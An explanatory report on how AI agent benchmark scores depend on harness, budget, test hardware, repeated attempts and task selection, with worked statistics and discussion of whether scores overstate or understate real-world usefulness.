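An agent's harness determines whether it can edit a spreadsheet with a script. The harness can also determine when to summarise old text and whether anything checks the work before the agent stops. A score therefore measures a model in a particular harness with a particular budget, and the same agent might score a few points higher or lower on another run by chance.

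*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) ran 19 models in five harnesses on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. Each model-harness pair attempted every task three times at each of three "effort" settings, which control how much the model reasons. This came to 84,600 attempts, up from 53,100 by 12 models in the November version. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion.

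The best and worst models were typically 47.9 percentage points apart in the same harness, while the best and worst harnesses were typically 8.3 points apart with the same model. The gap between models depends on which ones the study includes, since one weak model can widen it. Among the five highest-scoring models, the gaps were 7.9 points between models and 9.6 between harnesses, so someone choosing among those five has at least as much reason to consider the choice of harness as the choice of model.

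### Managers and auditors around the model

Some harnesses do much more than pass tool calls back and forth. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LongHorizon-Harness*, divide the work among three roles, usually all played by the same model:

1. A manager keeps a list of what the task requires and what is done, and sets the next subtask.
2. An executor carries out that subtask with a fresh context, so it doesn't have to read the whole history.
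3. An auditor inspects the files and programs without changing them. The manager marks a requirement as complete only if the auditor found evidence for it.

In one task, an agent had to collect evidence from a network-analysis program, but a dialog box stopped responding. In the ordinary harness, the agent kept returning to the box for more than 400 steps. In the new harness, the manager recorded the failure and sent later executors to get the evidence another way, which raised the score from 0.59 to 0.92.

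| Benchmark | Model | Ordinary harness | LongHorizon-Harness | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 51.8% | 80.7% | 2.3 times as many |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 69.7% | 77.2% | 24% fewer |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 8.3% | 3.6 times as many (output only) |
| OSWorld 2.0, 34 tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.6% | 35.3% | – |

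WeaveBench gives the clearest comparison, because both runs used Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, to carry out the work. On OSWorld 2.0, the ordinary agent took one screen action at a time while the new harness could also use the command line, so the tools changed along with the harness. The gains there are also small in absolute terms, from 3 tasks to 9 for Qwen and from 7 to 12 for Opus.

Extra tokens could explain part of Qwen's gain on WeaveBench, since an ordinary agent with 2.3 times the budget might also have improved. But they can't explain Opus 4.7's gain on WeaveBench's 17 game tasks, where its average score rose from 0.680 to 0.809 while its token use fell by a third.

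OneDayAgent also splits up the task and checks the result. Zheng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OneDayAgent*, tested the two parts separately on 104 everyday tasks, with GLM-5.2 as the model throughout:

| Version | Score | Minutes per task | Tasks that scored zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.771 | 27.6 | 9 |
| Splitting only | 0.804 | 38.1 | 3 |
| Checking only | 0.804 | 29.7 | 2 |
| Both | 0.821 | 53.6 | 5 |

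Chance probably produced some of the improvement from checking alone, which achieved two thirds of the full gain and took about two extra minutes. Checking can improve a result only by triggering a repair, and the version with checking alone repaired 3.9% of its tasks, or about four. Four repairs can't account for seven fewer zeros. The five-point gain from both parts is smaller than the effect of changing the model, since five models scored between 0.613 and 0.821 in the same harness.

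The harness's effect varies in other tests too. A fuller harness added seven points on HandsOffBench. One model gained 20.5 points on AgencyBench, but that gain almost disappeared in a second comparison.

### One harness for everyone, or each model's best?

Running every model in the same harness makes score differences easier to attribute to the models, but no harness is neutral. In WeaveBench's official results, Claude Opus 4.7 beat GPT-5.5 by 41.2% to 14.9% in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness. GPT-5.5 won by 35.1% to 13.2% in Codex, OpenAI's harness. In OpenClaw, which neither company makes, their scores differed by two tasks.

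ShellBench shows a milder version of this. Claude Fable 5.2 led by more than six points in Claude Code but came fourth in Codex. Three models each came first in at least one of the five harnesses.

The case for testing each model in its best harness is that customers buy a working product, and developers may train a model with their own software in mind. Epoch AI reports Terminal-Bench results for each combination of model and harness for a similar reason. However, the developer's own harness is often not the best one, and only two of the eight OpenAI and Anthropic models in ShellBench did best in their maker's harness. Choosing the best of several results also favours lucky ones, and developers with more money can try more harnesses.

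A common harness is better for studying models, and the harness a company would use is better for choosing a product. Testing every model in several harnesses serves both purposes but multiplies the cost. It also shows how models and harnesses interact, which neither approach alone would do. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents on one task, the ranking of harnesses reversed between models, and upgrading the model helped more than twice as much in one harness as in the others.

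### Limits on tokens, calls, time and money

Two agents with the same score can need very different budgets. On TAE-Bench, where Liu and colleagues gave all models the same harness and limits, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3.1-Pro each solved 28 of the 43 harder tasks:

| Model | Tasks solved | Calls per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 28 of 43 | 26.2 | 934,000 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 28 of 43 | 62.4 | 4,850,000 |
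| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22 of 43 | 23.9 | 813,000 |

A limit of 50 calls per task would probably interrupt many of Kimi's runs and few of Astra's. A limit on total tokens could put Kimi behind GPT-6.1 Sol. With 35 million tokens, Sol could attempt all 43 tasks and solve 22, while Kimi could attempt about seven and solve four or five. TAE-Bench didn't vary its limits, so these are estimates from averages. A model told about a tight limit might use fewer calls or tokens.

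ShellBench varied the effort setting, and the ranking changed. GPT-6.2 Astra was fifth at the lowest setting, with 50.5%, and first at the highest, with 66.4%. Gemini 4 Carbon fell from second to sixth.

Cost also changes which model is the better choice. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 61.4% of attempts at an estimated $0.19 each, and GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% at $1.10. The harness affects cost too. GPT-6 Astra cost $0.60 per attempt in a harness called Pi and $1.94 in OpenClaw, where it scored about three points lower.

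Tight budgets can also hide what a model can do. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gave models 10 to 1,000 times the usual budgets and let them submit repeatedly. Scores on several benchmarks kept rising beyond the usual budgets, and newer models generally scored higher at large budgets. A fixed budget can therefore understate progress between generations.

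In one version of the experiment, the agent learned after each submission whether its answer was correct, and the run ended at the first correct one. This setup is useful for measuring what a determined user could get from a model, especially when a program can check the answer. It is less informative about office tasks whose results are harder to verify. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve of scores against tokens used, which would let readers find the budget closest to their own.

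### Memory on the test machine

Coding agents install software and run programs, so the machine they work on affects the result. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* ran the same Claude model in the same harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six sets of limits on memory and processing power.

The strictest version stopped any run that exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources, even briefly. Technical faults spoiled 5.8% of attempts under that limit, 2.1% with three times the resources and 0.5% with no limit. Raising the limit up to threefold hardly changed the score, because most of the stopped runs would have failed anyway. Going from the threefold limit to no limit raised the score by almost four points, although technical faults fell by only 1.6 percentage points. The score was six points higher with no limit than under the strictest one.

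The second increase came partly from solutions that need a lot of memory. In one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large set of standard tools, which uses up all the memory under a strict limit. Others write the calculation themselves and need far less. The first approach works on a machine with more memory, so changing the machine can favour one model over another.

On SWE-bench, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points, probably because its tasks need fewer resources. Anthropic adds that time limits can also matter and that scores seem to vary with the time of day, but gives no measurements of either. It advises scepticism about leads under three points unless test conditions match. Terminal-Bench 4.0, released in August 2026, used Anthropic's method to reset its limits on time, processing power and memory, and has fewer timeouts than the previous version.

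### At least once, or every time

An agent's results vary between attempts at the same task, even with the same model, harness and budget. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k, which τ-bench uses to measure reliability, is the chance that all *k* succeed.

If each attempt has an independent 80% chance of success, then for four attempts pass@4 = 1 − 0.2⁴ = 99.8% and pass^4 = 0.8⁴ = 41%. The same average can also come from a much more consistent agent:

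| Agent | One attempt | At least one of four | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance on every task | 80% | 99.8% | 41% |
| Always completes 80% of tasks, never the rest | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Pass@k is the relevant measure when someone can recognise the good attempt, for example by running a program's tests. Pass^k matters more when the agent sends emails or makes payments without anyone checking.

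To estimate the measures for a task with *n* attempts and *c* successes, researchers count the possible groups of *k* attempts:

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*) and pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. They then average over the tasks. If an agent succeeds in three of five attempts, there are ten possible pairs. Both attempts succeed in three pairs and both fail in one, so pass@2 is 90% and pass^2 is 30%.

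In ShellBench, 42.9% of single attempts passed. At least one of three attempts passed in 59.9% of cases, and all three passed in 26.5%. If every case had the same 42.9% chance of passing on each attempt, these figures would be 81% and 8%. The actual results were much more consistent across attempts, partly because the tasks differ in difficulty and the models in strength. Still, when a given attempt passed, the other two also passed only 62% of the time (26.5 / 42.9), or 78% for GPT-6 Astra.

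Some of this inconsistency may come from the grading. A model graded 90 of the 100 tasks, and its grades matched human grades on 89.9% of the criteria in a sample, so an agent could do equally good work three times and still fail once.

Agents that look equal on one attempt can differ in reliability. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran agents 20 times on each of about 500 business tasks. Claude Opus 5 averaged 66.5% and GPT-5.4 averaged 65.4%, but Opus 5 completed 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times, compared with 30.6% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 completed 91.1% of the tasks at least once, compared with 79.1% for Opus 5. A user who can check results might reasonably prefer GPT-5.4, while Opus 5 looks safer for unattended work.

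### How far apart two scores must be

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each of their coding agents ten times on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent and settings. Setting the model's temperature to zero, which in theory makes it choose the same words every time, did not remove the variation. A reported improvement of two or three points could therefore come from a lucky run.

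Smaller benchmarks have a further problem, because another selection of tasks could have given a different score. For a score *p* on *n* independent tasks, the approximate 95% margin is

±1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

If an agent scores 20% on 108 tasks, the size of OSWorld 2.0, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 108), or about 7.5 percentage points. The agent's success rate on similar tasks could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 28%.

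The margin of error is larger for a difference between two agents than for a single score, because both scores are uncertain. If both agents score near 20% on separate sets of 108 tasks, a gap has to be about 11 points to be clear. Reliably distinguishing a true rate of 20% from one of 25% would take about 1,100 tasks per agent.

Giving both agents the same tasks helps, because a hard task then lowers both scores and the comparison can concentrate on tasks that only one agent completed. Suppose that agent A completes 22 of 108 tasks and agent B completes 14:

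| | Both complete | Only A | Only B | Neither | Chance of so uneven a split between equal agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large overlap | 14 | 8 | 0 | 86 | 0.8% |
| Small overlap | 4 | 18 | 10 | 76 | 18% |

If agents A and B were equally good, each task that only one of them completed would be equally likely to have been completed by either. If A completed all eight such tasks, that is strong evidence that A is better, but 18 out of 28 is not. Each agent's total score is the same in both cases, so readers can't distinguish the cases from a leaderboard that omits results for individual tasks.

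Repeating runs removes some of the luck, but it doesn't add tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore averages three runs on each of five tasks and treats the results as five observations per agent, not 15. ShellBench's figures for GPT-6 Astra suggest that, on 100 tasks, one attempt at each would give a margin of error of about 9.5 points, three attempts about 8.2, and unlimited attempts about 7.5, because the uncertainty from the choice of tasks would remain.

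Repeated runs are more valuable for comparing agents on a fixed set of tasks, though the comparison can take many of them. *Identical Runs, Different Results* estimates that, on its single coding task, detecting a model upgrade would take about 21 runs of each version, and telling the harnesses apart would take 39 to 113.

Repeating runs is expensive on long workflows. At about $72 per task, one pass through OSWorld 2.0 with Claude Opus 4.8 costs nearly $7,800. Three passes would cost about as much as the model tokens for all 84,600 ShellBench attempts, roughly $24,000 by the study's estimates. *BC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, used five runs per task as a compromise between reliability and cost. For the longest workflows, running more tasks will often make a score more informative than spending the same money on repeating a few.

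### What a reported score should state

At a minimum, readers need the following:

- **Model and harness:** the exact versions, the effort setting, the available tools and any changes made for the benchmark.
- **Budget:** the limits on tokens, calls, time and money, the share of runs that reached one, and the average cost per task.
- **Machine:** the guaranteed memory and processing power, and the point at which the system stops a run.
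- **Tasks:** the benchmark's release, the number of tasks and any that the testers left out.
- **Attempts:** the number per task, and whether the score is the average, the best attempt or the share of tasks passed every time.
- **Uncertainty:** a margin for the score and, in a comparison, the number of tasks that only one of the agents completed.
- **Excluded runs:** how the testers treated crashes and retries. Even ShellBench falls short here, since its archived records reproduce the published pass rates for only 79 of its 94 combinations of model and harness.

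## From benchmark scores to real jobs

Even a fully reported score depends on which tasks the designers chose. For example, most of OSWorld 2.0's workflows came from annotators who had learned each field from manuals and tutorials, so these workflows may not resemble an accountant's weekly work.

### Where tasks come from

Researchers who invent tasks control every detail, but they can include only the difficulties they think of. *ClawMark*, for example, could replace a table of rates overnight because the whole insurance claim was made up.

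Professionals know more of the difficulties in their work, and more than 50 of them wrote *Continual Learning Exam*. Its 600 levels are assignments in 89 roles, grouped into tasks of five levels each. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code did best. With one chance to revise after feedback, it cleared 47.7% of the levels, and it cleared all five levels in 23.3% of the tasks. But a professional who has to supply files and a definite expected result will probably choose a self-contained project and leave out the time spent finding out what the client wanted.

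The reason for choosing a task also matters. GDPval, which OpenAI released in 2025, selects tasks for their economic value. *JobBench* (2026) has 130 tasks from 35 occupations, chosen from duties that workers say they want to delegate. An agent could be good at the tedious parts of a job and poor at the valuable ones, or the reverse, so its scores on the two benchmarks could differ widely.

Building a benchmark from records of what people have asked agents to do avoids relying on anyone's idea of typical work. Koc and colleagues based ShellBench on real requests, but these were all personal. *DuMateBench* (Niu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses sessions from DuMate, an agent platform with millions of users.

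### From a recorded session to a task

Niu and colleagues turned anonymised sessions into 200 tasks as follows:

1. They discarded sessions with a single request or little use of tools and files.
2. Claude Opus 4.8 helped to pick one request from each remaining session. The conversation before that request became the task's history.
3. If the user had refined the request in later messages, they merged these into one complete instruction.
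4. They restored the user's files to their state just before the request, and dropped the task if an essential file was lost.
5. Human reviewers removed tasks that were ambiguous, unsolvable or unsafe, or that still contained private data or parts of the original solution.

The agent works in an environment with missing software, temporary network failures or irrelevant files, which tidier simulations leave out. Of the 200 tasks, 159 involve at least two of five broad kinds of work, such as writing code and editing office documents.

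The filtering leaves out much real use, including quick requests, confidential material and anything too vague to grade. Merging the messages also changes the task, because the agent receives at the start what the user took several turns to explain, and the user can no longer correct the agent halfway through.

Niu and colleagues' sample includes only work that people brought to DuMate, and no filter can add the rest. Users presumably ask for what they expect an agent to manage, so if a lawyer doesn't trust an agent with a contract, that task is missing from the sample. The sample is therefore a good one for studying the longer requests on one platform, but it provides little evidence of what share of an occupation an agent could take over.

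### Agents' Last Exam

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest attempt to cover occupations. It uses the US government's classification of occupations to define 55 fields of computer-based work. More than 250 experts helped build the benchmark. Experts submitted projects they had already completed, many of which had taken them days or weeks. By June 2026 the benchmark had 1,490 tasks, 323 of which were still awaiting a final check.

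Scripts do most of the grading, usually in two stages. To grade a program that guides a cutting machine, for example, a script first checks whether the tool would collide with anything. If it would, the score is zero. If not, the script measures how closely the finished surface would match the design. Some tasks need a model judge, for example to assess a video, but the judge answers only narrow yes-or-no questions.

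The public tasks fall into three overlapping tiers. Near-Term has 67 tasks that current agents can partly complete, Full-Spectrum has 55 tasks with at least one from every field, and Last-Exam has 38 of the hardest. The table shows the share of tasks that earned full credit:

| Model and harness | Near-Term | Full-Spectrum | Last-Exam | All public tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 38.1% | 22.7% | 0.0% | 24.0% |
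| GPT-5.5 in ALE-Claw, the researchers' harness | 32.8% | 23.6% | 2.6% | 23.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code | 34.3% | 20.9% | 0.0% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 26.9% | 10.9% | 0.0% | 15.8% |

These results were published in June, before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so they probably understate what agents can do now. The 2.6% is one task out of 38. The zeros are less dramatic than they look, because the hardest tier consists of tasks that most agents fail. Agents also made some progress on those tasks, and GPT-5.5 in Codex averaged a partial score of 11.2%.

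Full-Spectrum is the fairest tier for judging breadth, but it has only one task for each of its 55 fields. Each task also counts equally, however many people do that kind of work. So a 23% pass rate doesn't mean that an agent can do 23% of professional work, even if every task is authentic.

Sun and colleagues also classified the failures of Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code. About three quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing a poor approach. They attribute these failures to a lack of specialised knowledge. Agents often wrote improvised scripts when an expert would have used the field's software.

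Only about a tenth of the tasks are public, to keep the rest out of training data. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026) notes that GDPval and the Remote Labor Index likewise withhold tasks or reference work. Withholding this material also makes it hard for outsiders to look for faulty tasks like those in SWE-bench Verified.

### Better than a professional's, or good enough for a client

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index rely on human judgement, so they can include work that no script could grade. According to *DAYJOB* (2026), GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Experts say whether they prefer an agent's deliverable or a professional's, without knowing which is which. They rated 89% of the 220 public tasks as well specified, so these tasks are probably clearer than most requests at work.

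The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects and measures the automation rate, which is the share of projects where a client would accept the agent's work. The best agent's rate was 2.5% when the benchmark appeared in 2025, but that figure is too old to describe current agents.

An agent can do well by one standard and badly by the other because a comparison sets no minimum quality. It might win six out of ten comparisons against hurried professionals and still produce only two deliverables that a client would accept as they are. Similarly, bankers in BankerToolBench often preferred one model's work to another's but never called any of it ready to send unchanged. Conversely, if a client needs only a usable logo, ten adequate logos all pass, even if experts would prefer the professional's every time.

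The benchmarks also cover different work. Sun and colleagues mapped both onto the 55 fields in their own benchmark and found that GDPval covered 16 and the Remote Labor Index 14. A gap between an agent's two scores could therefore come from the projects as well as the grading standard. The same experts could judge the same deliverables by both standards to separate these effects.

In October 2026, the coding company Cognition launched *FrontierCode 2.0*, a programming benchmark that grades a change on whether a project's maintainer would merge it into the shared code. A change can pass every test and still fail this standard, for example because it duplicates a function the project already has. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November 2026, the best result in Anthropic's comparison. A change that fails can still be useful, since maintainers often ask for corrections and merge the next version.

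### Tasks that a machine can check

Most benchmark designers prefer tasks that a machine can grade, and this changes what benchmarks contain. Sun and colleagues tell contributors that "Design an RPG game with monsters" is unsuitable because there is nothing definite to check. They suggest reproducing an existing game, since a script can compare the copy's maps and characters with the original's. But reproducing a game doesn't test whether an agent can design a good one.

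In *LiveAgentBench*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) made the same trade-off with questions from sites such as Quora and Stack Overflow. Most were open-ended, so annotators rewrote them to have one short, fixed answer. The researchers rebuilt a task if more than half of the abilities and settings it involved no longer matched the original question, so a real question could change considerably and stay in the benchmark.

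Checkable tasks are also the easiest to train on, because reinforcement learning needs a reward for each attempt and a script can supply millions of them. Benchmark designers and AI developers both favour these tasks, so benchmark scores can rise faster than ability across a whole job.

Suppose 40% of the tasks in a job are checkable. An agent's success rate on these rises from 30% to 80%, while its success rate on the rest rises from 20% to 30%. A benchmark with only checkable tasks would show a gain of 50 points. Across the whole job, the success rate would rise from 24% to 50%, a gain of 26 points.

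Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* offers some evidence for this pattern. It found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to verify. Progress had not clearly sped up on a fourth measure, in which models work without external tools. The comparison is weak because the fourth measure also involves programming, and Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for it.

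METR tried to fill the gap with judgement tasks, which are included in the November 2026 results from Kinniment and colleagues. Newsroom America describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The first result is striking, but it's hard to interpret without knowing how many human proposals the same staff would have found useful. Researchers probably discard most of their own early ideas. An earlier test is consistent with it, though. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release in June and found that it solved some software tasks that no public model had solved. But on an open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information.

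### The case that scores overstate usefulness

Real assignments often have unclear goals, and a mistake can cost far more than the agent saves. If an agent saves $60 on each of nine tasks but makes a $1,000 mistake on the tenth, the employer loses $460 overall, despite the agent's 90% success rate.

The best evidence for this side comes from AI companies' own work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published the same month. Agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs trained models.

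Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that OpenAI's and Google's internal time horizons are far below what benchmarks imply. Naam estimates that the best models in early September had a time horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which would put the internal horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes. When the same models are compared, the ratios are 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

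METR did not measure the benchmark side of these ratios, which is extrapolated from an index of general capability. The choice of 80% also matters because real work includes tasks that nobody could finish as stated, an objection that Naam's article takes up. On the invented curve used earlier to explain METR's method, the horizon was 64 minutes at 50% success and about 16 minutes at 80%. If one task in ten were impossible, these would fall to about 51 and 8 minutes. If more than one in five were impossible, the agent would not reach 80% at any task length.

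OpenAI's figures suggest that some tasks fail at work for reasons that have little to do with their length. Agents that finish nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks probably have a 50% horizon of around two hours, which is roughly ten times the 80% horizon that Naam's ratio implies. In METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 50% horizon was only about four times the 80% horizon. Naam is probably right that benchmarks overstate how reliable agents are on their own, but a factor of 33 is a poor estimate of the difference in ability.

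### The case that scores understate usefulness

People at work can check an agent's work, which changes how much an employer gains or loses by using it. If a check costs $15 and catches nine mistakes in ten, the employer in the example gains $290 over ten tasks, even if an employee has to redo the faulty work. A benchmark that counts only unaided success would score the agent at 90% with or without the check.

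Employees can also choose what to delegate. If an OpenAI researcher had equal numbers of the two kinds of task and delegated everything, agents would succeed about 52% of the time. If the researcher delegated only the checks on training runs, they would succeed 79% of the time. Benchmark scores usually average over both kinds, so they don't account for employees' ability to tell them apart in advance.

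Experiments suggest that dividing the work can help more than correcting it afterwards. In tests by Feng and colleagues, human plans raised Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate by about 42 percentage points. In *Continual Learning Exam*, feedback and one revision raised the share of levels cleared by a median of 5.3 percentage points. The comparison is rough because the tasks and models differ, and a colleague could give more than one round of comments.

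METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight. The better model evidently made its users faster on this task, but both groups had an AI, so the pilot doesn't measure how much an agent adds to unaided work. The goal, a shorter running time, is also very easy to check.

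Spending is indirect evidence that agents are valuable. Some OpenAI researchers use as much as $23,000 of computing a day on coding agents, according to Udinmwen. The company presumably expects a return, but the amount spent doesn't measure what the agents achieved.

The largest estimate of the benefit comes from a November 2026 METR study of Anthropic. According to Newsroom America's summary, the study found that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress there. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic had METR redact what Naam calls the most compelling evidence. A company could get a clearer answer by randomly assigning staff to do similar projects with or without agents. It would then count the hours until a manager accepted each result, including checking and repairs.
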